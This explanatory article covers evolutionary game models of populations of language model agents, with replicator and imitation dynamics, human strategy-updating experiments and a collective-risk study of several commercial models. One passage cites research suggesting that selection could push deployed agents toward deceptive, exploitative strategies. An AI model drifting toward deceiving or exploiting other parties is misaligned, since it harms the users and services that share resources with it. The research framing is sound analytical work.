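# What evolutionary game models can and cannot predict about societies of language model agents

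## Evolutionary game models and societies of language model agents

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when each one's success depends on what others do. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, and social scientists and philosophers later applied it to human customs and norms. Researchers now apply it to groups of AI agents built on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. How far its predictions hold for these groups is unsettled and depends a good deal on the kind of prediction.

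*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same rate-limited online service, which slows down for everyone when total demand is too high. Each assistant can hold back or take as much capacity as its user could want. Taking more helps its own user, but all the users wait if too many assistants do it. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on a norm. They decide too quickly and too often for a user to approve each request, so the user controls only the general instruction given at the start.

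Something close to this already happens, and services can suffer without anyone misbehaving. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went down under traffic from crawlers competing to collect training data. In April 2026 GitHub, the dominant code-hosting platform, tightened the limits on its coding assistant Copilot. GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) attributes the change to "significant strain on our shared infrastructure" from use that could be legitimate. GitHub had started to expand its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 it was preparing for thirtyfold, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

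### Games, strategies and populations

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A payoff is a number representing how good the result is for one player. For an assistant, it might be the capacity obtained minus a penalty for delay.

The shared service is a social dilemma: each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The easiest example to calculate with is the public goods game. Each of *n* players holds one unit and either keeps it or pays it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor *k* and divides it equally among all the players, whoever paid. If *c* players pay in, a player's payoff in the version that Willis and colleagues use is

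$$\pi = \frac{k\,c}{n} + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the player kept the unit}\\ 0 & \text{if the player paid it in}\end{cases}$$

With four players and *k* = 2, a player who contributes a unit gets half a unit back, and so loses half a unit whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends with 2 units, and if none does, each ends with 1. With 64 players, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of a unit, so the incentive not to contribute is stronger, but each player still ends with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does.

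The conflict takes a different form in other social dilemmas. In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery, that regrows but collapses if they take too much. The rate-limited service is a similar but milder case, since its capacity returns when traffic falls. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group that misses a contribution target may lose everything they have kept. This game fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because players are tempted to leave contributing to others, but a player whose contribution would be just enough to reach the target can do better by making it.

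In a game with several rounds, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of play, rather than a single action. An example is "hold back in the first round, and afterwards hold back only if at least one other player did so last time". In a four-player game of seven rounds, where each player sees only how many of the others cooperated, Willis and colleagues count 5,461 histories to which a strategy may need to respond.

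A population is the pool of players who meet in these games, and its state is the share of players using each strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts the founding example, R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many mammals have about as many males as females, even in species where most males never mate, such as northern elephant seals. A member of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren than a member of the more common one, so neither sex has an advantage only when their numbers are equal. The payoffs, here counted in grandchildren, change each sex's share of the population, which in turn changes the payoffs, without any animal having to reason about it.

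An evolutionary model is a mathematical or simulated population in which strategies become more or less common according to the payoffs they earn. The strategies don't have to be inherited genetically. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses that "evolution" can mean cultural evolution, a change in beliefs and norms over time. When players copy successful neighbours, the share of the population using each strategy can change in much the same way as when successful animals leave more offspring.

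### What a language model agent is

A language model agent is a language model with a role, a goal and a way to act. Its moves depend on its prompt (the text it receives), including the history of play in that text. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), for example, each agent occupies a position in a network and chooses GREEN or BROWN. Its prompt includes a short role description, a goal ("maximize your own ECUs", a unit of money), a personal backstory and a brief explanation of the experiment. An agent that chooses GREEN earns 7 ECUs from each neighbour who also chooses GREEN, while an agent that chooses BROWN earns 10 from each neighbour who chooses GREEN. Neither earns anything from a neighbour who chooses BROWN.

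Training and the prompt determine what a language model agent does. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, first so that it continues human text well and then so that it behaves as they think an assistant should. A user can change an agent's behavior by rewording the prompt, without changing any payoff, and a developer can change it by using a new language model with the same prompt. An evolutionary model represents a player only by its strategy, with no separate training or prompt.

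Researchers therefore have to decide where the strategy comes from. Some ask the language model for a move in every round and infer a strategy, if there is one, from the moves. Willis and colleagues ask for a strategy in plain language before play begins, then have the same language model turn it into code, which plays unaltered. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, write the strategies themselves and put them in the prompts. Their "reluctant cooperator", for instance, defects until someone punishes it and cooperates from then on. When an agent with that prompt behaves as described, this shows that it can follow an instruction, but not whether the language model would have come up with the strategy unprompted.

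### Why apply evolutionary models to them

The argument for doing so is that several processes resembling selection could act on these agents. For example, users talk to one another and switch to whatever seems to work. Willis and colleagues simulate this with 512 users, who can tell each other which language model they use, whether they instructed it to be selfish or public-spirited, and how well they are doing. Users cannot pass on the assistant's strategy itself, because they seldom know it. A user talks to a random peer and is more likely to copy the peer's set-up the more the peer has out-earned them.

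Developers and regulators also select among AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, compares the training of a single system to the growth of a single organism. It likens developers', consumers' and regulators' choices about which systems to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. A developer who retires a system that performs poorly removes it from the population, regardless of how it was trained.

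Agents can also copy text from each other directly, which is much easier than changing a habit. In the simulation by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, eight agents in two groups eat out and split the bill, so anyone who orders the expensive meal passes part of its cost to the rest of the group. Afterwards, an agent compares its total with another agent's and may adopt the other's strategy, which is a few lines of English.

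Much of this work is motivated by the worry that selection could shape agents' behavior regardless of anyone's intentions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) suggests that if deceptive strategies kept winning, deployed agents "might drift toward exploitative behavior regardless of their initial objectives". It also raises the more hopeful possibility that cooperative strategies remain competitive even against deceptive ones. Both possibilities assume that payoffs determine which agents get copied. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits brand loyalty, switching costs and any other reason a user might keep an assistant that earns less. How much selection deployed agents undergo is an empirical question.

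### What agents do, and which agents become common

People may use an evolutionary model to predict what agents do within a game or which agents become common over time. They easily confuse the two because both affect the same statistic.

Suppose 100 assistants share the rate-limited service. Fifty have a cautious prompt and hold back in 90% of rounds, and fifty have a greedy prompt and hold back in 10%, so the overall rate is 50%. A month later it is 30%. Either of two changes could explain the drop. Users may have switched from cautious to greedy assistants, leaving 25 cautious and 75 greedy, with each kind behaving as before. Or no users may have switched, but the cautious assistants have reacted to the greedy ones and now hold back in only 60% of rounds, while the greedy ones have stopped holding back at all. To restore the old rate, an operator would have to work on users' choices in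 the first case and on the agents' reactions in the second.

Evolutionary models most directly describe how the shares of strategies in a population change. They start with a given set of strategies, calculate each one's payoff against the current mixture, and adjust the mixture accordingly. They can predict how players behave within a game only if we also assume that the players have already undergone selection for similar payoffs. That assumption is reasonable for seals, but usually not for language models, because their habits come from human text and their developers' idea of a good assistant, and neither usually rewarded them according to the payoffs of the game they now play.

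*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) illustrates the difference between an agent's response to a prompt and selection among rules. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten does not affect a player who simply picks the action with the highest payoff. It does affect an evolutionary model with payoff-based imitation, where players copy others with a probability that depends on the gap in payoffs. The gap becomes ten times as wide, so copying favours the more successful player more strongly. If a language model agent plays differently when the payoffs in its prompt are ten times larger, it is responding to the prompt and no agent has copied another. The observation therefore neither confirms nor refutes a prediction about selection among rules.

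### Levels, directions and resting points

Predictions also differ in how specific they are. The most specific kind gives an exact level, such as 30% of decisions showing restraint or 80% of users ending up with the greedy prompt. It succeeds if the measured figure falls within a margin that the forecaster set beforehand. To predict a level correctly, an evolutionary model of user choice needs the right payoffs, copying rule, starting shares and selection strength, meaning how strongly payoff differences affect who gets copied. Even a correct figure may be luck. In the example of the 100 assistants, a forecaster who predicted 30% restraint because users would switch prompts would seem to be right even if nobody had switched. Counting the prompts would reveal the error.

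A less ambitious prediction gives only the direction of a change, for example, that restraint will fall if groups grow from four assistants to 64. The prediction succeeds if the difference has the predicted sign and keeps it when researchers repeat the comparison with other prompts and language models. It fails if the sign is reversed, or if an experiment large enough to detect a difference finds none. A single correct sign is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. Five correct signs in five independent comparisons would occur by chance once in 32 tries. Direction is enough for many practical purposes. An operator considering splitting users into smaller pools mainly wants to know whether it would help or hurt.

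Evolutionary game models can also predict a long-run resting point, a state in which the population stays once it has arrived. A useful prediction names a stable resting point, one the population returns to after a small disturbance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does, a population of pure cooperators stays as it is until a few defectors arrive, and then defection spreads. A population of defectors is stable because it recovers when a few cooperators arrive. The prediction succeeds if populations with different starting mixtures move to the named point and return to it after a small disturbance, and it fails if they settle elsewhere or cycle. If there are several stable resting points, the forecaster must also say which starting mixtures lead to which, or settling at any of them will count as a success. If a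 few players keep changing strategy at random, the population never quite comes to rest, so the prediction has to be about the range of mixtures it stays near.

Willis and colleagues call their evolutionary analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it addresses the direction of selection but not how long any actual deployment would take to reach the outcome that selection favors. The label is candid, but a long-run prediction with no date is very hard to refute, because its defender can always say that more time is needed.

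An evolutionary model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another. It could predict the direction of every change correctly and still miss every level by forty percentage points, or predict where a population settles but not how it gets there. The same distinctions apply to behavior within a game, where we can ask how often agents cooperate, whether they cooperate more when the stakes rise, and what pattern they settle into after many rounds.

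### From the experiment to the deployed agents

Almost all of these tests use games that researchers have built, which raises the problem of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in the setting of interest. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) distinguish between generalising a finding from a sample to the population it came from and transporting it to a different population, which is usually harder. Applying results from a laboratory game to commercial assistants normally requires transporting, because the agents in the experiment are not a sample of the deployed ones. The deployed agents have different prompts and tasks, and often a different underlying language model.

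Findley and colleagues also insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs. It therefore makes little sense to call a simulated society of agents realistic or unrealistic overall. An experiment might give decent grounds for expecting restraint to fall in larger groups but none for expecting it to fall to 30%.

An older objection to evolutionary explanations, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is that a model can produce nearly any result with suitable adjustments to its dynamics and starting point, so it shows only how something could have come about. That may be disappointing when the aim is to explain a human custom that already exists. But large societies of language model agents are new enough that whether something could happen in them is often an open question, and an evolutionary model that answers it is useful. Using that answer as a forecast still requires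 showing that the model's copying rule and starting mixture resemble the real ones.

Findley and colleagues list mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time as things that can differ between a study and its target. For language model agents, the mechanism might be imitation of high earners in the simulation but habit or price in the market. The outcome might be a choice between two words in the simulation but actual consumption of a service in the market. Time is perhaps the most awkward difference, because a finding about how an agent plays can go out of date as soon as a provider withdraws the model, even if the game and the users stay the same. In the notice that tightened Copilot's limits, GitHub also withdrew a version of a language model from one of its subscription plans.

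## What the theory predicts and what it assumes

A difference between an experiment and a deployment matters only if the prediction depends on what differs. Evolutionary game theory is best known for predicting that cooperation dies out in a social dilemma. The public goods game is simple enough to show why the theory predicts this and what would have to change for the prediction to fail.

### The replicator equation in a public goods game

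Take a very large population in which a share *x* of players always pay in (cooperators) and the rest always keep their unit (defectors). Chance sorts the players into groups of *n*, and each group plays once. Whatever a player does, the other *n* − 1 members of the group include (*n* − 1)*x* cooperators on average. A cooperator adds one more contribution to the pot, while a defector adds nothing and keeps a unit. Their average payoffs are

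$$\pi_C = \frac{k}{n}\big[(n-1)x + 1\big], \qquad \pi_D = \frac{k}{n}(n-1)x + 1$$

and the defector's advantage is

$$\pi_D - \pi_C = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

A defector's advantage over a cooperator doesn't depend on the share of cooperators, *x*, because both kinds of player benefit equally from other people's contributions.

Replicator dynamics turns this advantage into a prediction about shares. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its current size times the difference between its payoff and the population average. For cooperators, with a dot for the rate of change over time and a bar for the average, this gives

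$$\dot{x} = x(\pi_C - \bar{\pi}) = -x(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

because the average payoff is $x\pi_C + (1-x)\pi_D$. As long as both strategies are present, *x*(1 − *x*) is positive, so the direction depends only on whether *k* is smaller than *n*. If it is, cooperation declines towards zero from any mixture. If *k* is larger than *n*, contributors get back more than they put in and cooperators take over. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, reach the same result and explain that the equation has two readings. It describes animals that reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and also people who copy a better-performing action with a probability proportional to the gain they expect.

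With *k* = 2, the defector's advantage is 0.5 in groups of four and about 0.97 in groups of 64. In the equation's solution, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially at this rate. A population that starts with 90% cooperators falls to 10% after 8.8 units of time in groups of four, and after 4.5 in groups of 64. The equation leaves the unit of time undefined, so we can predict that cooperation collapses about twice as fast in the larger groups, but not whether it takes days or years.

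The average payoff is 1 + *x* for either group size, because every unit contributed is doubled. Selection therefore roughly halves the average payoff in a population that starts with nearly everyone cooperating, even though the strategy that spreads earns more than the other at every moment.

### Luck in finite populations

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which is reasonable only if the population is very large. In a population of *N* players, a strategy with a lower payoff sometimes spreads by chance. If nothing reintroduces lost strategies, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which is called fixation. Evolutionary models of finite populations therefore specify who replaces whom at each step.

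The Moran process, which comes from population genetics, picks one player with probability proportional to fitness and adds an identical copy of it. It then removes a player at random, so the population size *N* stays the same. Fitness is a weighted mix of a constant and the game payoff, and the weight on the payoff sets the selection strength.

Payoff-based imitation suits users and companies better. A randomly chosen player looks at another and copies that player's strategy with probability

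$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta}}$$

where Δ is how much more the other player earned and β is the selection strength. If β is zero, payoffs are irrelevant and *p* is always one half. If β is very large, players copy anyone who earned more and no one who earned less. At moderate values they usually copy in the right direction but sometimes adopt the strategy of someone who is doing worse.

If payoffs make no difference, each of the *N* players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually takes over, so a single newcomer has a 1/*N* chance of fixation. Selection favours a strategy if a single player using it has a better chance than this neutral benchmark.

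In a finite population, the defector's advantage in the public goods game is slightly larger than before, because a cooperator cannot be its own groupmate:

$$d = 1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k(n-1)}{n(N-1)}$$

For 100 players in groups of four with *k* = 2, *d* is 0.515. It still does not depend on the mixture, and for this case Traulsen and Hauert give an exact formula. A single defector among cooperators takes over with probability

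$$\rho_D = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta d}}{1 - e^{-\beta d N}}$$

and replacing *d* with −*d* gives the chance of a single cooperator among defectors. With β = 1, the defector succeeds 40% of the time, against a neutral benchmark of 1%, while the cooperator's chance is below one in 10²². With β = 0.01, the figures are 1.3% and 0.8%, so both strategies depend mostly on luck.

To get a long-run prediction, researchers often assume that new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. Under this rare-mutation approximation, the population is almost always uniform and occasionally switches from one strategy to another. The fixation probabilities determine how much time it spends in each uniform state. If cooperators and defectors arise equally often by mutation, the population in this example consists entirely of cooperators about 38% of the time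 when β = 0.01 and practically never when β = 1. Traulsen and Hauert require a mutation rate much smaller than 1/*N*², which is one in 10,000 for 100 players.

The formula for *d* also shows why population size can matter for reasons other than luck. If the whole population is a single group, then *N* = *n* and *d* is 1 whatever the multiplier. Everyone shares the same pot, so a defector always finishes one unit ahead of a cooperator, even when *k* = 5 and *n* = 4, where a contributor gets back 1.25 units for each unit contributed and would lose by withholding it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect with language models in a collective-risk dilemma. Selection within a single group of six favoured the language model that contributed least, but when the risk was moderate or high, selection among 30 agents in randomly mixed groups favoured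 one that contributed exactly its fair share.

### What happens when all payoffs are multiplied

Multiplying every payoff by a constant λ multiplies every payoff difference by λ too. The replicator equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = -\lambda\,x(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The population goes through the same mixtures in the same order, λ times as fast. This difference in speed isn't substantive because the unit of time was arbitrary.

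Under payoff-based imitation, the payoff gap Δ appears only in the product βΔ, so multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. With β = 1, a player copies someone who is 0.5 ahead with probability 0.62, and someone who is 5 ahead with probability 0.99. In a very large population with two strategies, scaling the payoffs changes only how fast the population changes, which depends on the difference between the probabilities of copying in each direction. That difference is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for the smaller gap and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for the larger, so tenfold payoffs speed up the change only about fourfold. As *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out, this imitation rule reproduces the replicator equation only when selection is weak. With three or more strategies, scaling the payoffs can also change the path the population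 follows, because the difference in copying probabilities grows less than proportionally as gaps get large.

In a finite population, the constant can also change the level of cooperation. The 100 players in the earlier example spend 38% of their time in full cooperation at β = 0.01 and almost none at β = 1. Multiplying their payoffs by 100 would have the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to 1. The predicted effect of payoff size therefore depends on the evolutionary model. The replicator equation predicts no effect on the path, but models of imitation in a small population can predict a large effect.

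A value of β also means little unless we know the unit of payoff. Huynh and colleagues set β to 1, as do Willis and colleagues, but this setting favors high earners strongly in the first simulation and only mildly in the second. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, each player starts with 40 units and β applies per unit, so a player who is 5 units ahead is nearly certain to be copied. Willis and colleagues first rescale payoffs so that the lowest possible payoff is 0 and the highest is 1. Even the largest possible gap then leads to copying only 73% of the time. In their public goods game with groups of four, a constant defector's average lead over a constant cooperator is 0.25 on this scale, which gives a 56% probability of copying.

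All of this concerns copying between players. Whether an agent plays differently when the payoffs in its prompt are scaled up is a separate question. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, theory predicts no change only if the stated payoffs are everything the agent cares about and its choices don't depend on how the numbers are written. The prompts in that experiment also include a story about a criminal interrogation and a persona for each agent, neither of which scales with the payoffs.

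### What the predictions rest on

The derivation includes only the payoffs written into the game. Suppose that whoever does the copying also values each contribution at *g* units. The defector's effective advantage is then 1 − *k*/*n* − *g*. In groups of four, selection favors contributors if *g* is above 0.5; in groups of 64, *g* must exceed about 0.97. The value *g* reflects the preferences of whoever does the copying, not those of the language model. A generous model that contributes and earns less will still become less common if users choose assistants by earnings alone, because its generosity affects only what it does within the game.

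The theory also assumes that each player has a fixed strategy, which others copy exactly. A fixed strategy can still react to events, but the assumption fails if a provider replaces the language model, because the same prompt and history may then produce a different move. Fixation also depends on exact copying, because a population of defectors stays uniform only if copies of defectors are defectors. The simulation by Willis and colleagues deliberately relaxes this assumption. A user who copies a peer's set-up may get a different strategy that the same language model wrote for the same instruction. Selection in the simulation therefore acts on the average success of the family of strategies that a model wrote for an instruction, and one very successful strategy raises that average only slightly.

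Spontaneous changes of strategy, or mutations, are supposed to be rare and to favour no direction. If every player also switches strategy at a rate *u*, regardless of payoff, the replicator equation for the public goods game gains a term:

$$\dot{x} = -\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)x(1-x) + u(1-2x)$$

In groups of four with *k* = 2, cooperation now settles at 2% if *u* is 0.01 and at 29% if *u* is 0.25. Selection acts in the same direction in both cases, but forecasting the level of cooperation requires knowing *u*. In repeated games, mutation can change the whole pattern. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) considers a population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and players of tit-for-tat, who start by cooperating and then repeat the other player's last move. Unconditional defection dominates unless there is mutation, which can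 make the population cycle between cooperation and defection or spiral into a lasting mixture, with substantial cooperation either way. Biased mutation could also sustain cooperation that earns no payoff, for example if careless copying turns defectors into cooperators more often than the reverse, so an experimenter has to measure the bias separately from selection.

The theory links payoffs to the shares of each strategy by assuming that players imitate those with higher payoffs. If players copied the most common strategy instead, payoffs would have no effect and the initial majority would win. Other rules use payoffs without requiring players to copy anyone. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* uses introspection dynamics, in which a player considers whether a different strategy would have served it better. The paper argues that imitation becomes less plausible when players face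 different partners, since a strategy that works for one may not work for another. In a large population playing the public goods game, introspection and imitation both favor defection when *k* is below *n*. The two rules differ in the single group of four with *k* = 5. Introspection favors contributing there because it raises a player's own payoff by 0.25, while imitation favors defection because defectors earn one unit more than contributors.

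Random encounters are essential to the conclusion that cooperation dies out. Suppose that each groupmate has the player's own strategy with probability *r* and otherwise comes from the population at random. Cooperators then meet more cooperators than defectors do, and cooperation spreads if

$$r > \frac{n-k}{k(n-1)}$$

For *k* = 2, the threshold is one third in groups of four and 0.49 in groups of 64. A platform that grouped users by their record could therefore reverse the prediction without changing any payoff. Letting users leave could also reverse it. Traulsen and Hauert analyse a public goods game in which players may abstain for a fixed income, which is more than they would earn in a group of defectors but less than in a group of cooperators. Defectors do well among cooperators, abstainers do better than defectors, and cooperation can recover once most players abstain. With strong selection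 and rare mutation, the population spends half its time abstaining, a quarter cooperating, and a quarter defecting. If everyone has to play, it spends almost all its time defecting.

Evolutionary models usually treat players as varying independently, which is doubtful when many of them are copies of one language model. If 100 assistants each independently hold back with probability one half, the number holding back will be between 40 and 60 in most rounds. If they all react identically to the same prompt, it will be either 0 or 100. The average is 50 in both cases, but the load on the shared service varies far more in the second. Independence also justifies using the number of players as *N* in the formulas for fixation. With 512 users spread evenly over three language models, one provider's update could change a third of the population in a day, whereas in the Moran process and in pairwise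 imitation players change one at a time.

Finally, the derivation assumes that players don't communicate. Communication alone would not remove the defector's advantage, since players can make and break promises to contribute without penalty. But it allows strategies that the derivation leaves out, such as contributing only if everyone else has promised to, and it may influence who plays with whom. Repeated play also allows strategies that reward or retaliate, and the conditions under which these sustain cooperation need separate analysis. A prediction from a one-shot game without communication is therefore weak evidence about how agents that can negotiate will behave.

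Willis and colleagues simulate assistants that are silent and anonymous and meet in random groups, so evolutionary analysis is appropriate for them. The analysis still relies on assumptions about users, some of which researchers have tested on people.

### How people change their strategies

A population of language models might behave differently than an evolutionary model predicts because language models are unusual, or because the evolutionary model does not describe any real players very well. Experiments with people help distinguish between these explanations.

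In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues put 400 biology students into groups of 16 on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose edges joined up. In each of 25 rounds, students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money, making a single choice to cooperate or defect against all four neighbours. They then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 of the groups and changed every round in the other ten.

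The groups with fixed neighbours produced 5,760 decisions in which a student could keep or change an action. At the start, 62% of them fitted the rule "imitate the best", which is not impressive when there are only two actions to choose from. The fit improved over the rounds. A student was more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other action had earned more, as payoff-based imitation predicts, and the fitted β was about 1.2. (That number belongs to this experiment's payoff scale, and there is no reason to carry it over to a game with other units.)

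Mutation was far more frequent than the theory assumes. Even when all four neighbours had acted the same way as the student, leaving no different action to imitate, cooperators switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. For a population of 16, the rare-mutation approximation requires a mutation rate well below 1/256, or 0.4%. The spontaneous switching also broke up any clusters of cooperators, who in theory should have protected one another where neighbours were fixed. Cooperation started at about 70% whether or not neighbours were fixed, and its later course did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

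The 25% may not be a fixed human mutation rate. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) simulated a similar game and found that random switching raised average payoffs over 25 rounds, so the students may have experimented because it raised their payoffs in that set-up. The measurement also counts every change of action as a change of strategy. A student who planned from the start to cooperate for a while and then exploit trusting neighbours would be counted as a mutant. Researchers who infer mutation rates from the moves of language model agents face the same difficulty.

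The evidence for imitation is weaker than it first looks. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data from all 400 students and found that defection was almost always the action with the highest payoff in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be imitating the most successful player. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which made real imitation impossible, apparent imitation was only slightly less common than in the actual data, though the difference was statistically significant. They also found a pattern that does not involve payoffs. When many neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, while students who had just defected were less likely to start cooperating.

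Other attempts to reproduce human play with simple rules have had similar trouble. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, simulated players who imitated the most successful players reached cooperation levels of either zero or close to 100%, never the level people showed. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several updating rules and found that only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all the experimental results.

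Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, ran a more direct test with 144 people. Everyone saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 saw what their neighbours earned. The probability of switching rose with the payoff gap in both conditions, but more than twice as steeply when earnings were visible. People seem to respond to others' success when they can see it, although Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that resentment at being outearned could produce the same behaviour. Total cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both conditions, so the cooperation rate alone would not have revealed the difference in switching.

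Public goods experiments suggest that contributions can decline as predicted without imitation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, had 616 people play in groups of four for nine rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. No one saw a groupmate's earnings. Contributions fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what groupmates contributed. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that people were mostly learning from experience that contributing loses money. Other researchers attribute the decline to disappointment with less generous groupmates. On either account, contributions fall as the replicator equation predicts, but not because people copy those who earn more. The equation is less accurate about where contributions settle, since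 cooperation in such experiments rarely disappears altogether, as *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes.

These results are a fairer standard for language models than the evolutionary models alone. Frequent unexplained switching, or a poor fit to "imitate the best", would not distinguish language model agents from students. Nor would contributing when the money helps nobody. Before the main game, 82% of the participants in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment contributed to a group whose other members were computers playing at random. But their average contribution to computer partners fell with experience, from 41% before the main game to between 27% and 35% after it, depending on what they had been shown. Language model agents that saw their own payoffs every round and kept contributing as before would depart from human behaviour as well as from the theory.

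## Whether agents respond to payoffs and risk

An agent that reads the payoffs in its prompt could adjust to them at once, without copying other agents. If agents do this well, new incentives change their behaviour within the game. Otherwise, incentives can affect behaviour only by changing which agents people keep using. The public goods game is a poor test of this because keeping the unit pays best at any multiplier below the group size. An agent that always kept it would therefore make the best-paying choice even if it ignored the payoffs. The collective-risk dilemma is a better test because the best plan for the group changes at a known level of risk.

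### The collective-risk game

In Huynh and colleagues' version, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*, the risk. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

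A group that reaches exactly 120 keeps 20 units per player on average. A group that contributes nothing keeps 40 units per player with probability 1 − *p*. Every other total is worse than one of these, because contributions that fall short of the target achieve nothing and contributions beyond it are wasted. The best attainable average payoff is therefore

$$\max\{\,40(1-p),\ 20\,\}$$

and the better plan switches at *p* = 1/2. At a risk of 10%, contributing nothing is worth 36 units per player. At 90% it is worth only 4, so the group should pay for safety.

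A player's best contribution depends on what the others contribute. If nobody else contributes, a single player can add at most 40 units and cannot reach the target, so contributing nothing is an equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing only its own behaviour) at every risk below certainty. In the only other equilibria, the pool reaches exactly 120 and no player contributes more than 40*p*. These exist only when *p* is at least 1/2, because below that each player would contribute less than 20 and six players could not reach 120. At high risk, then, both reaching the target and contributing nothing can be equilibria, and the analysis does not determine which one a group will reach.

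Within a group, everyone faces the same pool and the same lottery, so expected payoffs differ only because contributions do. If players *i* and *j* contribute *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ in total,

$$u_i - u_j = c\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where *c* is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − *p* if it did not. Whoever contributes less earns more than the rest of the group, even when the missing contribution ruins everyone. Suppose the risk is 90%, five players contribute 20 units and the sixth contributes 18. The pool ends at 118, and the five can expect 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. Had the sixth player paid the last 2 units, all six would have had 20.

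### Contributions at different levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. They chose products that a company might deploy in large numbers rather than the most capable ones. In 550 of the games, six copies of the same model played each other at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100%, and each model played ten games at each level. Some later games used a neutral prompt with an added goal: "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units.

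| Language model | Original prompt, risk 0 | Risk 10% | Risk 90% | Selfish goal, risk 0 | Risk 10% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
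| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, every language model except Grok contributed close to the fair share at every positive risk. Their averages at risks of 50% and above differed from those at lower positive risks by at most 0.2 units, while the best plan's contribution rises by 20 units. Grok contributed 6 units more at 90% than at 10%, but the difference shrank to 2 when the researchers ran the same prompt again. With only ten games per condition, a difference of that size is not reliable.

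People respond to risk in this game as they should, succeeding more often when it is higher, although they were far from optimal at high risk. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, and Huynh and colleagues report that Milinski's human groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Groups of Claude, Gemini or Grok agents reached it in every game at both risk levels, while groups of Qwen agents never reached it at either.

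Strong risk aversion could explain flat contributions above zero risk. A player who dislikes gambling may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40, although the gamble is worth 36 on average. Economists often describe such preferences with a coefficient γ, where 0 means indifference to risk and higher values mean stronger aversion. For γ below 1, a player prefers the certain 20 if

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

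which is 0.85 at a risk of 10%. At γ = 1 or above, any positive risk is enough to make the certain 20 preferable. So the fair share at low risk is not in itself a mistake.

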